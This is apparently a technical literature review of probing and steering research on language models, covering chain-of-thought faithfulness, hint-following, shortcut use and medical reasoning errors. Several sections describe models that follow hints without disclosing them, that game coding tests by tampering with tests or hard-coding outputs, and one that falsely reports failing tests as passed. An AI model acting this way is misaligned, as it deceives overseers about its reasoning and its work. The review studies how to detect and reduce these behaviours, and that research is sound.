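Hint experiments usually count a trace as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the trace does not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this rule treats incomplete traces as dishonest, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. In their experiments, the rule flagged at least 80% of traces in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. Yet in some models, more than half of the flagged traces passed another test of faithfulness, such as whether the answer changes when an ellipsis replaces the reasoning.

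However, these tests don't measure whether a trace reveals the reasons behind the model's argument. A trace that argues for the hinted answer can strongly affect the outcome without revealing why the model argued for that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with a professor's hint, at least one of 16 traces did so for nearly 90% of questions, which they take as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But if each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. A monitor normally reads only one trace, so it would see a mention just 13% of the time. With hints in metadata, sampling more traces hardly increased the chance of finding a mention.

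In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) make the stronger point that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning. They tested this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, using 40 traces in which the model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, placed the partial trace after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each point.

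The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. For most traces, the rate rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The written steps were therefore causes of the answer, but the hint had influenced which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. They call reasoning influenced in this way "nudged reasoning". Such a trace contains no lie, so a probe trained to detect dishonest steps might find nothing, even if the hint slightly influenced many steps.

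### Steering models to disclose what influenced them

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to try to make models acknowledge such cues. The cues pointed to wrong answers and included a professor's opinion, a metadata tag and an improper insider tip. The basic vector was the difference in means between traces that acknowledged a cue and traces that did not. They made two other types of vector, one from templates and one by optimizing directly towards chosen sentences.

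Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. When the cue was the professor's opinion, steering raised the share of traces that acknowledged it by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 6 on GPQA. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, the changes were mostly close to zero.

On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B chose the cued answer about as often with steering as without it (35% of the time, up from 32%). This is some evidence against the explanation that it acknowledged the cue more often only because steering had drawn its attention to the cue. Among the cued answers, the share that did not acknowledge the cue fell from 31% to 5%, or from roughly 15 cases to 3. Steering also lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points and made slightly more traces repetitive or incoherent.

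Surprisingly, vectors built from one cue or dataset worked about as well on another as vectors built for it, and a vector optimized towards a general intention to consider the problem's hints did as well as the rest. This suggests a general tendency to mention hints, but not necessarily to give the real reasons for an answer, because the researchers also counted traces in which the cue had made no difference. For example, a trace that attributes the answer to a professor's hint when the hint had no effect discloses the cue but misdescribes the reasoning.

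Across the four cues on GPQA, the probes' AUROC did not predict the effect of the steering vectors in any of the three models. These probes were weak, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.70. Nguyen and colleagues used them to choose which layer to steer, so a better layer might have produced larger effects.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* reports a stronger effect for a narrower behaviour, faithfulness to a source document. The researchers compared Gemma 3 27B's activations on 82 pairs of documents, mostly about social bias, with one document in each pair opposing a claim and the other confirming it. Steering along the resulting direction raised the share of faithful responses from 76% to 93% in 100 cases. In a separate test on 30 difficult cases, removing the direction corrected 11 of 12 unfaithful responses and made one of 18 faithful responses unfaithful. The paper calls this an "override direction" and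 says it does not represent faithfulness as a value. Removing whatever makes a model depart from a document can make its answers more faithful, even if the model has no direction for faithfulness itself.

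## Reliance on shortcuts: recall, bias and reward hacking

Following a hint is one way for a model to reach an answer without working it out. More generally, a shortcut is a route to an answer or a reward that skips the intended work. Three kinds matter here:

- Recall: the model repeats a memorized solution to a problem that should test its reasoning.
- Cognitive bias: the model picks an answer because it sounds plausible. For example, it judges that a former activist is more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.
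- Reward hacking: the model gets a program past a faulty test without solving the problem, for instance by writing in the outputs that the test expects.

Recall, bias and reward hacking may have nothing in common inside the model. Recall retrieves stored information, bias gives too much weight to a feature of the prompt, and reward hacking can take careful reasoning about what a test checks. They also don't all involve low effort. In one trace that Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) quote in *Breaking Bad*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B considers cheating after 23 failed attempts at a programming problem.

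Whether recall, bias and reward hacking count as shortcuts depends on what the person who set the task intended. For example, a program that prints 12 is a correct solution if the task is to print 12, but a hack if the task is to add any two numbers and the only test is 5 + 7. For one direction to mark every shortcut, the model would have to represent the intended work, compare it with what it is doing, and store the result. Most experiments test for a direction that marks something narrower.

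### A direction for reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They computed a difference-in-means vector between reasoning questions and recall questions from activations at the last token before the answer. The reasoning questions included GSM8K and a multilingual version of it. The recall questions included factual questions from PopQA and humanities questions in Chinese. Both sets also drew on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, which GPT-4o divided by rating how much reasoning each question needs.

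The vector separated the two groups across subjects, formats and languages. Position along the vector also correlated with GPT-4o's rating, with rank correlations of 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary between the groups.

Hong and colleagues steered the base models by adding the vector on reasoning questions and subtracting it on recall questions. They tuned the steering strengths on separate data. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with steering.

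| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, where steering in opposite directions helped on both halves. Base models often handle multiple-choice formats badly, so some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning or recall. The baseline is also an unsteered model rather than one steered with a random vector.

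Hong and colleagues then steered Llama on 184 MMLU-Pro questions that it had got wrong and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Accuracy rose from zero to 21%. But because the questions were selected for wrong answers, any disturbance could only raise accuracy. Random guessing would get about 10% right, since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options.

### The type of question or the way of solving it

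GPT-4o rated the questions, not how the models answered them, so a GSM8K problem counts as reasoning even if the model has memorized the solution. GPT-4o also classed as recall a question about how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high, though a physics teacher might call that a test of reasoning.

The best evidence that the direction affects how the models solve problems comes from GSM-Symbolic. This benchmark contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details, so memorized answers are of little use. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a small subtraction slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues infer that the models may answer some GSM8K problems from memory. If so, the "reasoning" questions used to build the vector included some that the models answered from memory,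 and the vector doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from recall. The larger drop on GSM-Symbolic may also occur because the altered problems are harder and therefore more sensitive to any disturbance.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested simpler explanations for why a direction in Qwen3-0.6B separates reasoning questions from recall questions. When the reasoning questions came from MATH-500 and the recall questions from PopQA, length alone separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, so Nabi added two more datasets and matched the groups by ranges of length, which gave 400. Length then scored 0.664, while the difference-in-means direction still scored 1.000. But a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.991, so very little of the separation needs a reasoning direction to explain it.

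A sharper test would compare a memorized problem with a version that differs only in its numbers. If the direction tracks how the model solves problems, the two versions should have different positions along it, whereas their positions should be nearly the same if it tracks the type of question.

### The direction moves during further training

Even a direction for the type of question could be useful if it stayed stable during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) uses one in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses to each problem and learns from how each scores relative to the group. The paper's method, DiRL, also rewards responses for novelty relative to those on the reasoning side of the direction. It extracts the direction once and keeps it fixed throughout training.

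In August 2026, Nabi tested whether such a direction stays the same after training by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public GRPO-trained version. The cosine similarity between the two models' difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15. Probe weights gave almost the same figures. A new probe on the trained model again reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the model still represented the distinction, but along a different direction. The backtracking vectors from Llama's base and reasoning versions were more similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74.

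The old direction may still work despite a cosine similarity of 0.45. That is far above the magnitude of about 0.03 typical for two random vectors with 1,024 entries, and even nearly perpendicular truth probes sometimes transferred well. Nabi computed the AUROCs by testing each direction on the model it came from, so they don't show whether the old direction would still separate the new activations, which is what matters for DiRL.

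### Cognitive bias in chat models and reasoning models

Training can also change how a model responds to steering. For *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 test items in 11 categories of bias, including framing, the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is). The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the tempting wrong answer, or "lure", on 33.2% of items, and the version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 did so on 25.5%.

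They then steered both models on the three most vulnerable categories, using the direction of a linear probe applied before the answer. In the chat model, the lure rate moved steadily from 69% at one steering extreme to 31% at the other, and every output stayed coherent. In the distilled model, the same procedure at four layers produced no consistent trend, and the rate varied by only 5 percentage points, although a linear probe could still decode the bias distinction from that model's activations.

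The steering may simply have been too weak, because Liu and Sreedhar did not adjust its strength to each model. In a related test on the distilled model's final answer, the intervention hardly changed the model's output probabilities. They also found that the linear separation changed over the chain of thought, so a direction found before the reasoning begins may fit later tokens poorly. Their conclusion doesn't rule out that a better-calibrated intervention would work.

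Other reasoning models may have little bias to steer. Among the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, the lure rate was 19.6% for the chat version and 0.4% for the reasoning version. A lower lure rate doesn't always mean more correct answers, since a model can avoid the lure and still be wrong.

The contrast used to build a bias direction also affects what a probe can detect. *CogBias* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that mention the same heuristic, with one encouraging the model to use it and the other warning against it. For example, one version includes the suggestion that options listed first may deserve closer attention, while the other includes the advice that order is no guide to quality. A probe can't distinguish the two versions by detecting a mention of the heuristic, but it can do so by detecting which advice the model has read, much as deception probes can detect an instruction to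 deceive.

Logic puzzles allow a more direct test. The argument "All roses need water, and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" is invalid, but a biased model accepts it because its conclusion is true. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering against this bias raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 58.2% to 73.6%. A constant vector had no useful effect on two other models, which needed steering that varied with the input. Changing the sign of the vector also shifted accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so the vector may partly control how readily the model says "valid".

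*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports larger gains from mapping the activations for an argument towards those for its abstract form. Mistral 7B's score rose from 30.2 to 96.1 on a measure that combines accuracy with a penalty for bias. The mapping can move each argument's activations differently, so its success is not evidence for a single bias direction.

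### Reading hacks from code

Reward hacking leaves clearer evidence, because a researcher can inspect the program and the tests. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing code and seeing test results. The prompts permitted shortcuts; under a neutral prompt, shortcuts appeared in only 0.9% of attempts. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained tampered tests, hard-coded outputs or similar shortcuts.

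The results depended heavily on whether the labels marked attempted or successful shortcuts. A model that deletes one failing test while another still fails has attempted a shortcut without succeeding. On problems where the model could edit the tests, linear probes trained on successful shortcuts detected successful ones with an AUROC of 0.987. They scored 0.303 on attempts in general, far worse than guessing, because their training labels had counted failed attempts as harmless. Linear probes trained on all attempts scored 0.962. The test set also contained only 333 successful shortcuts, 80% of them from three problems.

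Jiang and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, so their probes could not succeed just by detecting which problems make cheating more likely. The linear probes averaged 0.974, and a version that used the eight highest-scoring tokens reached 0.987. However, a classifier that used 22 features of the finished files and no activations scored 0.985. The activations were more useful before the code was complete, and the eight-token probe already scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the last round.

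Even among coding shortcuts, the signal was not fully general. When probes were tested on a type of shortcut left out of their training, they detected tricks in the solution with an AUROC of 0.99, but tampering with tests with an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82. On another benchmark, the eight-token probe's AUROC fell to 0.634, while a probe that combined the tokens differently reached 0.917.

Length is hard to control for here because skipping work often makes a solution shorter, so removing every effect of length could remove part of the property itself. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares a "shortcut" direction with directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The shortcut direction separated hacking from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.970, while the three control directions scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Verbosity is a poor explanation for the separation, although position along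 a verbosity direction is not the same as the number of tokens.

### Where the hacking examples come from

A probe can also detect where its training examples came from. The classifier in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) is trained on outputs from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions, so it may partly be detecting which version produced an output.

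An experiment in July 2026 had a similar problem. It used steering vectors to sort solutions into hacks and clean ones during Qwen3-4B's training, so that whatever the model learned from the hacks could later be deleted. The vectors were built from small sets of paired cheating and clean solutions. At first, another model supplied many of the hacks, and sorting with one of these vectors cut the final hacking rate from 32% to zero. But a vector contrasting vampires with werewolves also cut it to zero, because almost any meaningful direction could separate the other model's solutions from Qwen3-4B's own.

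When Qwen3-4B wrote all the solutions itself, the vectors were too imprecise to identify hacks reliably. The score combined precision (the share of flagged solutions that are hacks) with the share of hacks caught, weighting precision more heavily, and a perfect score was 1. In the residual stream, vectors from the paired solutions scored 0.33 and 0.37, while a vector for vampires versus werewolves scored 0.26. A vector fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69. The choice of example pairs was therefore part of the problem, but better pairs alone might not have produced a reliable classifier.

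### Judging a solution and predicting its reward

A single label for hacking may also combine several things the model represents separately. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (June 2026) distinguished three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the test will accept it, and reasoning about how to exploit the difference. The test's score is a "proxy reward" because it stands in for the real goal.

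Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had known loopholes. Throughout training, they asked the model to assess the same candidate solutions to the same problems. Because the solutions were fixed, a probe could not succeed by detecting which hack the model currently tended to write. Two judge models rated the answers from 0 to 5 on each ability. For each ability, the researchers took the activations at the last token before the model's answer and subtracted the average for low-rated answers from the average for high-rated ones.

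The vectors predicted high ratings with AUROCs of 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting the reward and 0.85 for reasoning about exploits. Their AUROCs were still 0.81 to 0.86 on types of loophole not used to construct them. Ratings for predicting the reward and reasoning about exploits correlated at 0.58, while those for judging correctness and reasoning about exploits correlated at only 0.28. These labels describe how the model assesses a solution, so the vector for judging correctness may not represent whether the solution is correct.

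The separation matters because a model can write the same hack while believing it is correct or believing it is wrong. At step 40 of training, the model's reasoning defended 82% of the fixed hacks as correct. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. A probe that detects whether the model thinks a hack is wrong would therefore miss most of the early cases.

Beigi and colleagues report that the three signals appeared at around steps 22, 43 and 96, well before hacking became frequent at step 164. However, they computed the vectors at step 200 and applied them to earlier versions of the model. If GRPO rotates directions as much as Nabi found, a weak early signal may only mean that the model represented the ability along a different direction at that stage.

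Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy without the tests barely changed, going from 61% to 59%. Removing the directions also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the tests and increased ordinary failures, so the directions seem to support using knowledge of the tests in general, not only cheating.

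### Deciding to hack or to decline

A vector meant to represent hacking can also capture the act of making a decision. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, which only a hack can pass. They computed one vector by comparing sentences in which the model chose to hack with the rest of the same trace, and a second in the same way from sentences in which it declined. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of sentence usually come late, just before the model acts. Meek and colleagues therefore scaled both vectors to unit length and subtracted the decline vector from the hack vector.

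The steering method caps activations along a unit vector v instead of shifting every activation by a constant amount. If an activation h has position p along v, and p is above a threshold τ, the method replaces h with h − (p − τ)v. It leaves other activations unchanged. Capping cut hacking from 27% to 3% or less without a significant loss on the original problems. Simply giving the model a list of principles against hacking cut it to 2%.

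The coding vectors also reduced hacking in tasks without code after Meek and colleagues retuned the thresholds. Adding the hack vector while the model wrote short stories made the protagonists lie more often, and subtracting it had a smaller effect. This suggests that the direction is not specific to faulty tests. However, it could represent a general tendency towards bad behaviour just as well as the use of shortcuts, and the experiments did not cover recall or cognitive bias.

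### Steering hacking without a hacking direction

A direction can control reward hacking without representing it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had three models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved hacking. The difference-in-means vector for "going badly" was nearly perpendicular to a version of the value axis, although both should track whether the work is succeeding.

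In Qwen3.6-27B, position along the vector rose over the ten turns before a hack and fell afterwards. The size of the rise separated cheating runs from others with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed level predicted cheating, because 73% of honest runs reached the level at which others cheated.

Subtracting the vector lowered the rate of hacking on one task from 97% to 39%. Subtracting a vector for desperation lowered it to 64%, one for impossible tasks to 80%, and even one for nostalgia to 83%, while a random vector had no effect. The change was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the direction contributes to ordinary hacking. Doubling the strength ended the hacking, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. The pressure to cheat seems to be linked to the ability to notice failure.

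The pattern differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction did not distinguish hacking runs from honest failures, yet subtracting it still cut hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it cut hacking from 42% to 20% on problems with impossible tests, but had no effect on a business task where the supposed cheat was to open and copy a competitor's work. The instructions did not make clear whether copying was allowed, and Gemma's reasoning showed no clear sign that it considered copying wrong. The researchers may have labelled as a shortcut something the model did not represent as one.

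## A medical study in which probes worked and steering did not

When steering fails, it does not necessarily mean that the model doesn't represent what the researcher labelled. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, May 2026) reported that a linear probe could detect a type of reasoning failure in Llama 3.1 8B, but that steering did not correct it. Liu attributes this to entanglement, meaning that the signal shares a direction with the computation that produces the answers, so changing one disturbs the other. The experiments are good evidence that steering failed, but much weaker evidence for this explanation.

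### Errors on questions the model usually gets right

The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark based on US medical licensing exams. Llama answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, writing out its reasoning. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking" if their reasoning traces were longer than 200 tokens. Over 99% of wrong traces met the length condition. Overthinking made up 31% of the 34,532 wrong traces, and Claude Haiku sorted most of the others into factual errors and faulty logic.

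A wrong trace therefore gets the label because the model usually answers the question correctly, not because it reasoned for too long. If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, about three of its ten traces will be wrong, and all three count as overthinking even if the right answer never appears in them.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured literal overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then loses it by continuing to reason. They found 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the 379 points the model kept the right answer all four times. The model and subject differ from Liu's, but the result suggests that many errors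 labelled as overthinking did not come from thinking too long.

The label also combines failures that call for different corrections. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models continue from successive points in their own failed solutions to mathematics problems. In a "near miss", the model could still reach the right answer from every point tested, but in other traces a single step almost eliminated the chance of recovery. Both kinds of failure can happen on questions a model usually solves, but for the second kind, steering would have to act before that step.

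### A weak signal, reported as a stronger one

Liu used 12,000 traces for the probes: 2,000 from each of the three types of failure, and 6,000 correct traces from the same questions. The probes read the activation at the last token of the response. The main probe had to separate overthinking from the other two types of failure.

The abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but according to the body of the paper, it is the ordinary accuracy. Two thirds of the failures were not overthinking, so a probe that always predicted "not overthinking" would be right 66.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, was 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe correctly classified only 34% of the overthinking failures but 90% of the others, and its AUROC was 0.672.

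The same confusion exaggerates how much of the signal appears during reasoning. Liu compares a probe's balanced accuracy of 54.4% at the end of the question with 71.6% at the end of the response. The comparable figure for the end of the response is 62.3%, so accuracy rises by about 8 points instead of 17.

Another probe, more relevant to correcting errors, separated overthinking traces from correct traces on the same questions with 81.5% accuracy. Because the questions were the same, their difficulty alone can't explain this accuracy. But the probe uses the activation from after the model has answered, when it is too late to change the reasoning.

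### Twenty-nine ways of steering

Liu computed a difference-in-means vector for each type of failure, pointing from failed traces to correct ones, and scaled it to unit length. Liu then added a multiple α of a vector at layer 16 while Llama answered the 1,273 MedQA test questions. Other versions used probe weights, steered several layers at once, took the vectors from the end of the prompt, or combined up to five directions. These five families of methods gave 29 configurations. The table shows some of the results.

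| Vector | α | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the type of failure | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.953 |
| Specific, at five layers | 1.5 | −1.6 | 0.280 |
| Specific, from the end of the prompt | 1.5 | +1.6 | 0.241 |
| Overthinking probe, layer 17 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.296 |
| Overthinking probe, layer 17 | 3.0 | −3.8 | 0.010 |
| Component shared by all failures | 1.5 | −12.1 | below 0.001 |

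No configuration significantly improved accuracy. The abstract describes all 29 effects as approximately zero, but seven of them were significant losses.

A small benefit remains possible. The 95% confidence interval for the first row of the table runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, and Liu puts the power of each test at about 20%. If each test has a 20% chance of detecting a true gain of at least 2.5 points, 29 independent tests would all miss it with a probability of 0.8²⁹, or about 0.15%. Liu argues that this probability is far lower, below 10⁻¹⁵. The tests are also not independent, because they share questions and use related vectors.

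The vectors did change the model's answers. The first vector in the table corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 correct ones wrong. To check further that the code worked, Liu used it to steer refusal on 50 borderline requests. Steering towards refusal raised the number of refusals from 4 to 9 at the best setting, while steering the other way had no clear effect. This shows that the code can influence behaviour in the intended direction, but the effect was small and occurred at later layers and a higher strength than most of the medical tests used.

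Steering also failed to improve accuracy in another model and on other questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, nine steering configurations changed MedQA accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a probe trained on the medical traces detected overthinking with a balanced accuracy of 61.4%. Steering Llama on these questions with the specific vectors had no net effect on accuracy, while steering several layers lowered it by 6.7 points and steering with the shared component lowered it by 7.0.

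### What the specificity ratio measures

Liu's first argument for entanglement uses a new measure, the specificity ratio. Let v be the vector for one type of failure and s the average of the vectors for all three. The ratio is the share of v's squared length that lies outside the direction of s:

specificity = ‖v − (projection of v onto s)‖² / ‖v‖².

For overthinking, the ratio was 0.119, so 88% of the vector was shared with the average. For refusal, the ratio was 0.999. Liu infers that refusal has its own direction and can be steered, whereas overthinking overlaps with the computation needed for the task.

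However, the ratio mainly restates that the three failure vectors are similar. If three unit vectors all have a cosine similarity of c with one another, each has a specificity of 2(1 − c)/3. The average similarity in Llama was 0.82, which gives 0.12. This similarity is unsurprising because each vector is the difference between correct and incorrect traces. It shows that different types of wrong answer differ from right ones in much the same way, but not that the model uses this difference to work out its answers.

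The comparison with refusal is also uneven, because the refusal vector was not part of the average. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has an expected specificity of 1 − 1/4096, or about 0.9998, so refusal's ratio of 0.999 is close to what chance would produce. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's ratio fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335.

Even with a fairer comparison, two cases cannot establish that low specificity causes steering to fail, and Liu calls the measure a source of hypotheses rather than a validated predictor. Another result in the paper counts against that explanation, because steering with the probe weights worked no better than steering with the difference-in-means vectors, even though the probe weights were five to six times as specific.

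Adding the shared component lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, which suggests that this direction matters to the model's answers. But steering also shifted answers towards one dominant option, so part of the drop may come from a preference for a particular letter. The drop did not recur in Qwen, where adding the shared component changed accuracy by +0.5 and +0.8 points, although overthinking had a similarly low specificity there (0.152). Unless the steering was too weak in Qwen, the Qwen result is hard to reconcile with entanglement as a general explanation.

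### Erasure as a test of entanglement

Liu removed the overthinking direction at layer 16, which corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing each of ten random directions instead raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. Removing a direction that carries only an error signal should do no harm, and Liu concludes that the overthinking direction is tied to the computation of the answer.

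This is the best evidence for entanglement, but it has several weaknesses:

- The random directions were tested on only 300 questions. Removing the overthinking direction did more harm there than any of the ten, but the worst of eleven equivalent directions would be the overthinking one 9% of the time by chance.
- A random direction is too easy a control. On average, it contains only 1/4096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it takes away almost nothing. A fairer control would use directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the overthinking direction.
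- The abstract calls the method LEACE, an established technique for removing everything a linear probe could use. A footnote explains that it was a simpler projection along the difference in means. A variant that adjusted for variation within each group cost 2.1 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12).

Erasure may not have removed the information. In a separate analysis, Liu removed all three failure vectors and tested whether a probe could still tell the types of failure apart. The probe's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 25.8% when Liu computed the vectors from the same traces used for the test, but by only 0.2 points when the vectors came from different traces. The activations must contain the same information along other directions. Later layers could still use those directions, so the model's loss of accuracy after erasure does not show how it performs without the information.

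Liu also acknowledges another interpretation of the erasure result, which is that the model may need this direction to reason correctly. The probe would then be detecting part of the computation itself, not a separate error signal entangled with it.

### Explanations that do not need entanglement

A weak signal could account for much of the steering failure. The spread of activations within a group was two to four times the distance between the group averages. Even when Liu moved each overthinking activation by the exact difference between the averages, only 58% ended up closer to the correct group. A vector that fits individual traces this poorly will often push them the wrong way. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the vector from the more accurate probe (81.5%) did not reliably help either.

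The vectors may also have been poorly suited to many of the tokens they steered, because Liu derived most of them from the end of the response but applied them throughout it. Liu also used a correctness probe trained on final tokens to decide when to steer. The probe classified 93% of the tokens within a response as more likely to lead to a wrong answer than a right one. The model answers most MedQA questions correctly, so the probe was clearly unreliable at those tokens.

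The traces and the steering tests also differed in temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Liu collected the traces at a temperature of 0.8 but tested steering at 0.1, where the model already gets most of the overthinking questions right, leaving few such errors to correct. Vectors for correctness at the two temperatures had a cosine similarity of only about 0.41. Still, steering at 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions, so the temperature difference alone does not explain the failure.

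A further possibility is that, as in the ChainSearch puzzles, the vectors did not contain the step needed to correct any particular answer.

Liu also uses the logit lens to explain why steering failed, in support of a three-regime account of when steering works. The overthinking direction promotes unrelated words and fragments such as "Knight" and "hra", which suggests that it is not aligned with the model's output. But *Steerable but Not Decodable* found vectors that steered a model even though the logit lens could not decode the answer, so an incoherent list of words does not rule out steering.

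Liu had some success with a different kind of intervention, a small non-linear network trained to move overthinking activations towards the average correct activation, by an amount that depended on the activation. It raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025), correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Adapting the change to each case may have helped, but this is a single result after many failed attempts, and accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

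Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, obtained a similar gain on the same 1,273 questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Strengthening features that were active around reasoning words raised accuracy from 56.8% to 59.7%. They ranked features by accuracy after steering, so selection may account for part of this gain. If the gain is real, strengthening chosen features can help with medical reasoning even though Liu's failure vectors did not.

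### Using the signal to decline to answer

A signal that can't be used to correct answers may still help identify unreliable ones. Liu trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out traces from the training questions and 0.610 on the test questions. The best of five simple measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of the most likely token, reached 0.569. If the model declined to answer the 40% of test questions on which the probe was least confident, its accuracy on the rest would be 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

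Other methods were better at identifying doubtful answers. Asking the model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, although the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Measuring agreement among ten sampled answers gave 0.804 on the training questions, but took ten times as much compute. The probe needs only one response and does not change it.

Liu's comparison lacks a classifier that uses only the response text. Subhnil and colleagues included one for mathematics, using eleven features such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for their probe on the activations, so most of what the probe detected was also available from the text.

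Their probe missed some kinds of error more often than others. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the traces in which a single step had ruined the solution as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of near misses. Declining to answer when the probe gives a low rating would therefore leave many of these single-step errors undetected. A probe trained differently on the same activations did worse on near misses instead, so the result depends on the training as well as on what the model represents.

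### Clinical triage and tool use

Liu cites two studies in which probes were nearly perfect but the models still failed to act on the information, though both studies are less clear-cut than this summary suggests.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A linear probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while a keyword search of the model's responses found that it had flagged only 45% of the hazards. They call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things. The keyword search also missed many warnings, and an improved version raised the share of hazards flagged to 73%.

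The probe may have picked up on the source of each case rather than medical knowledge. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier using only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

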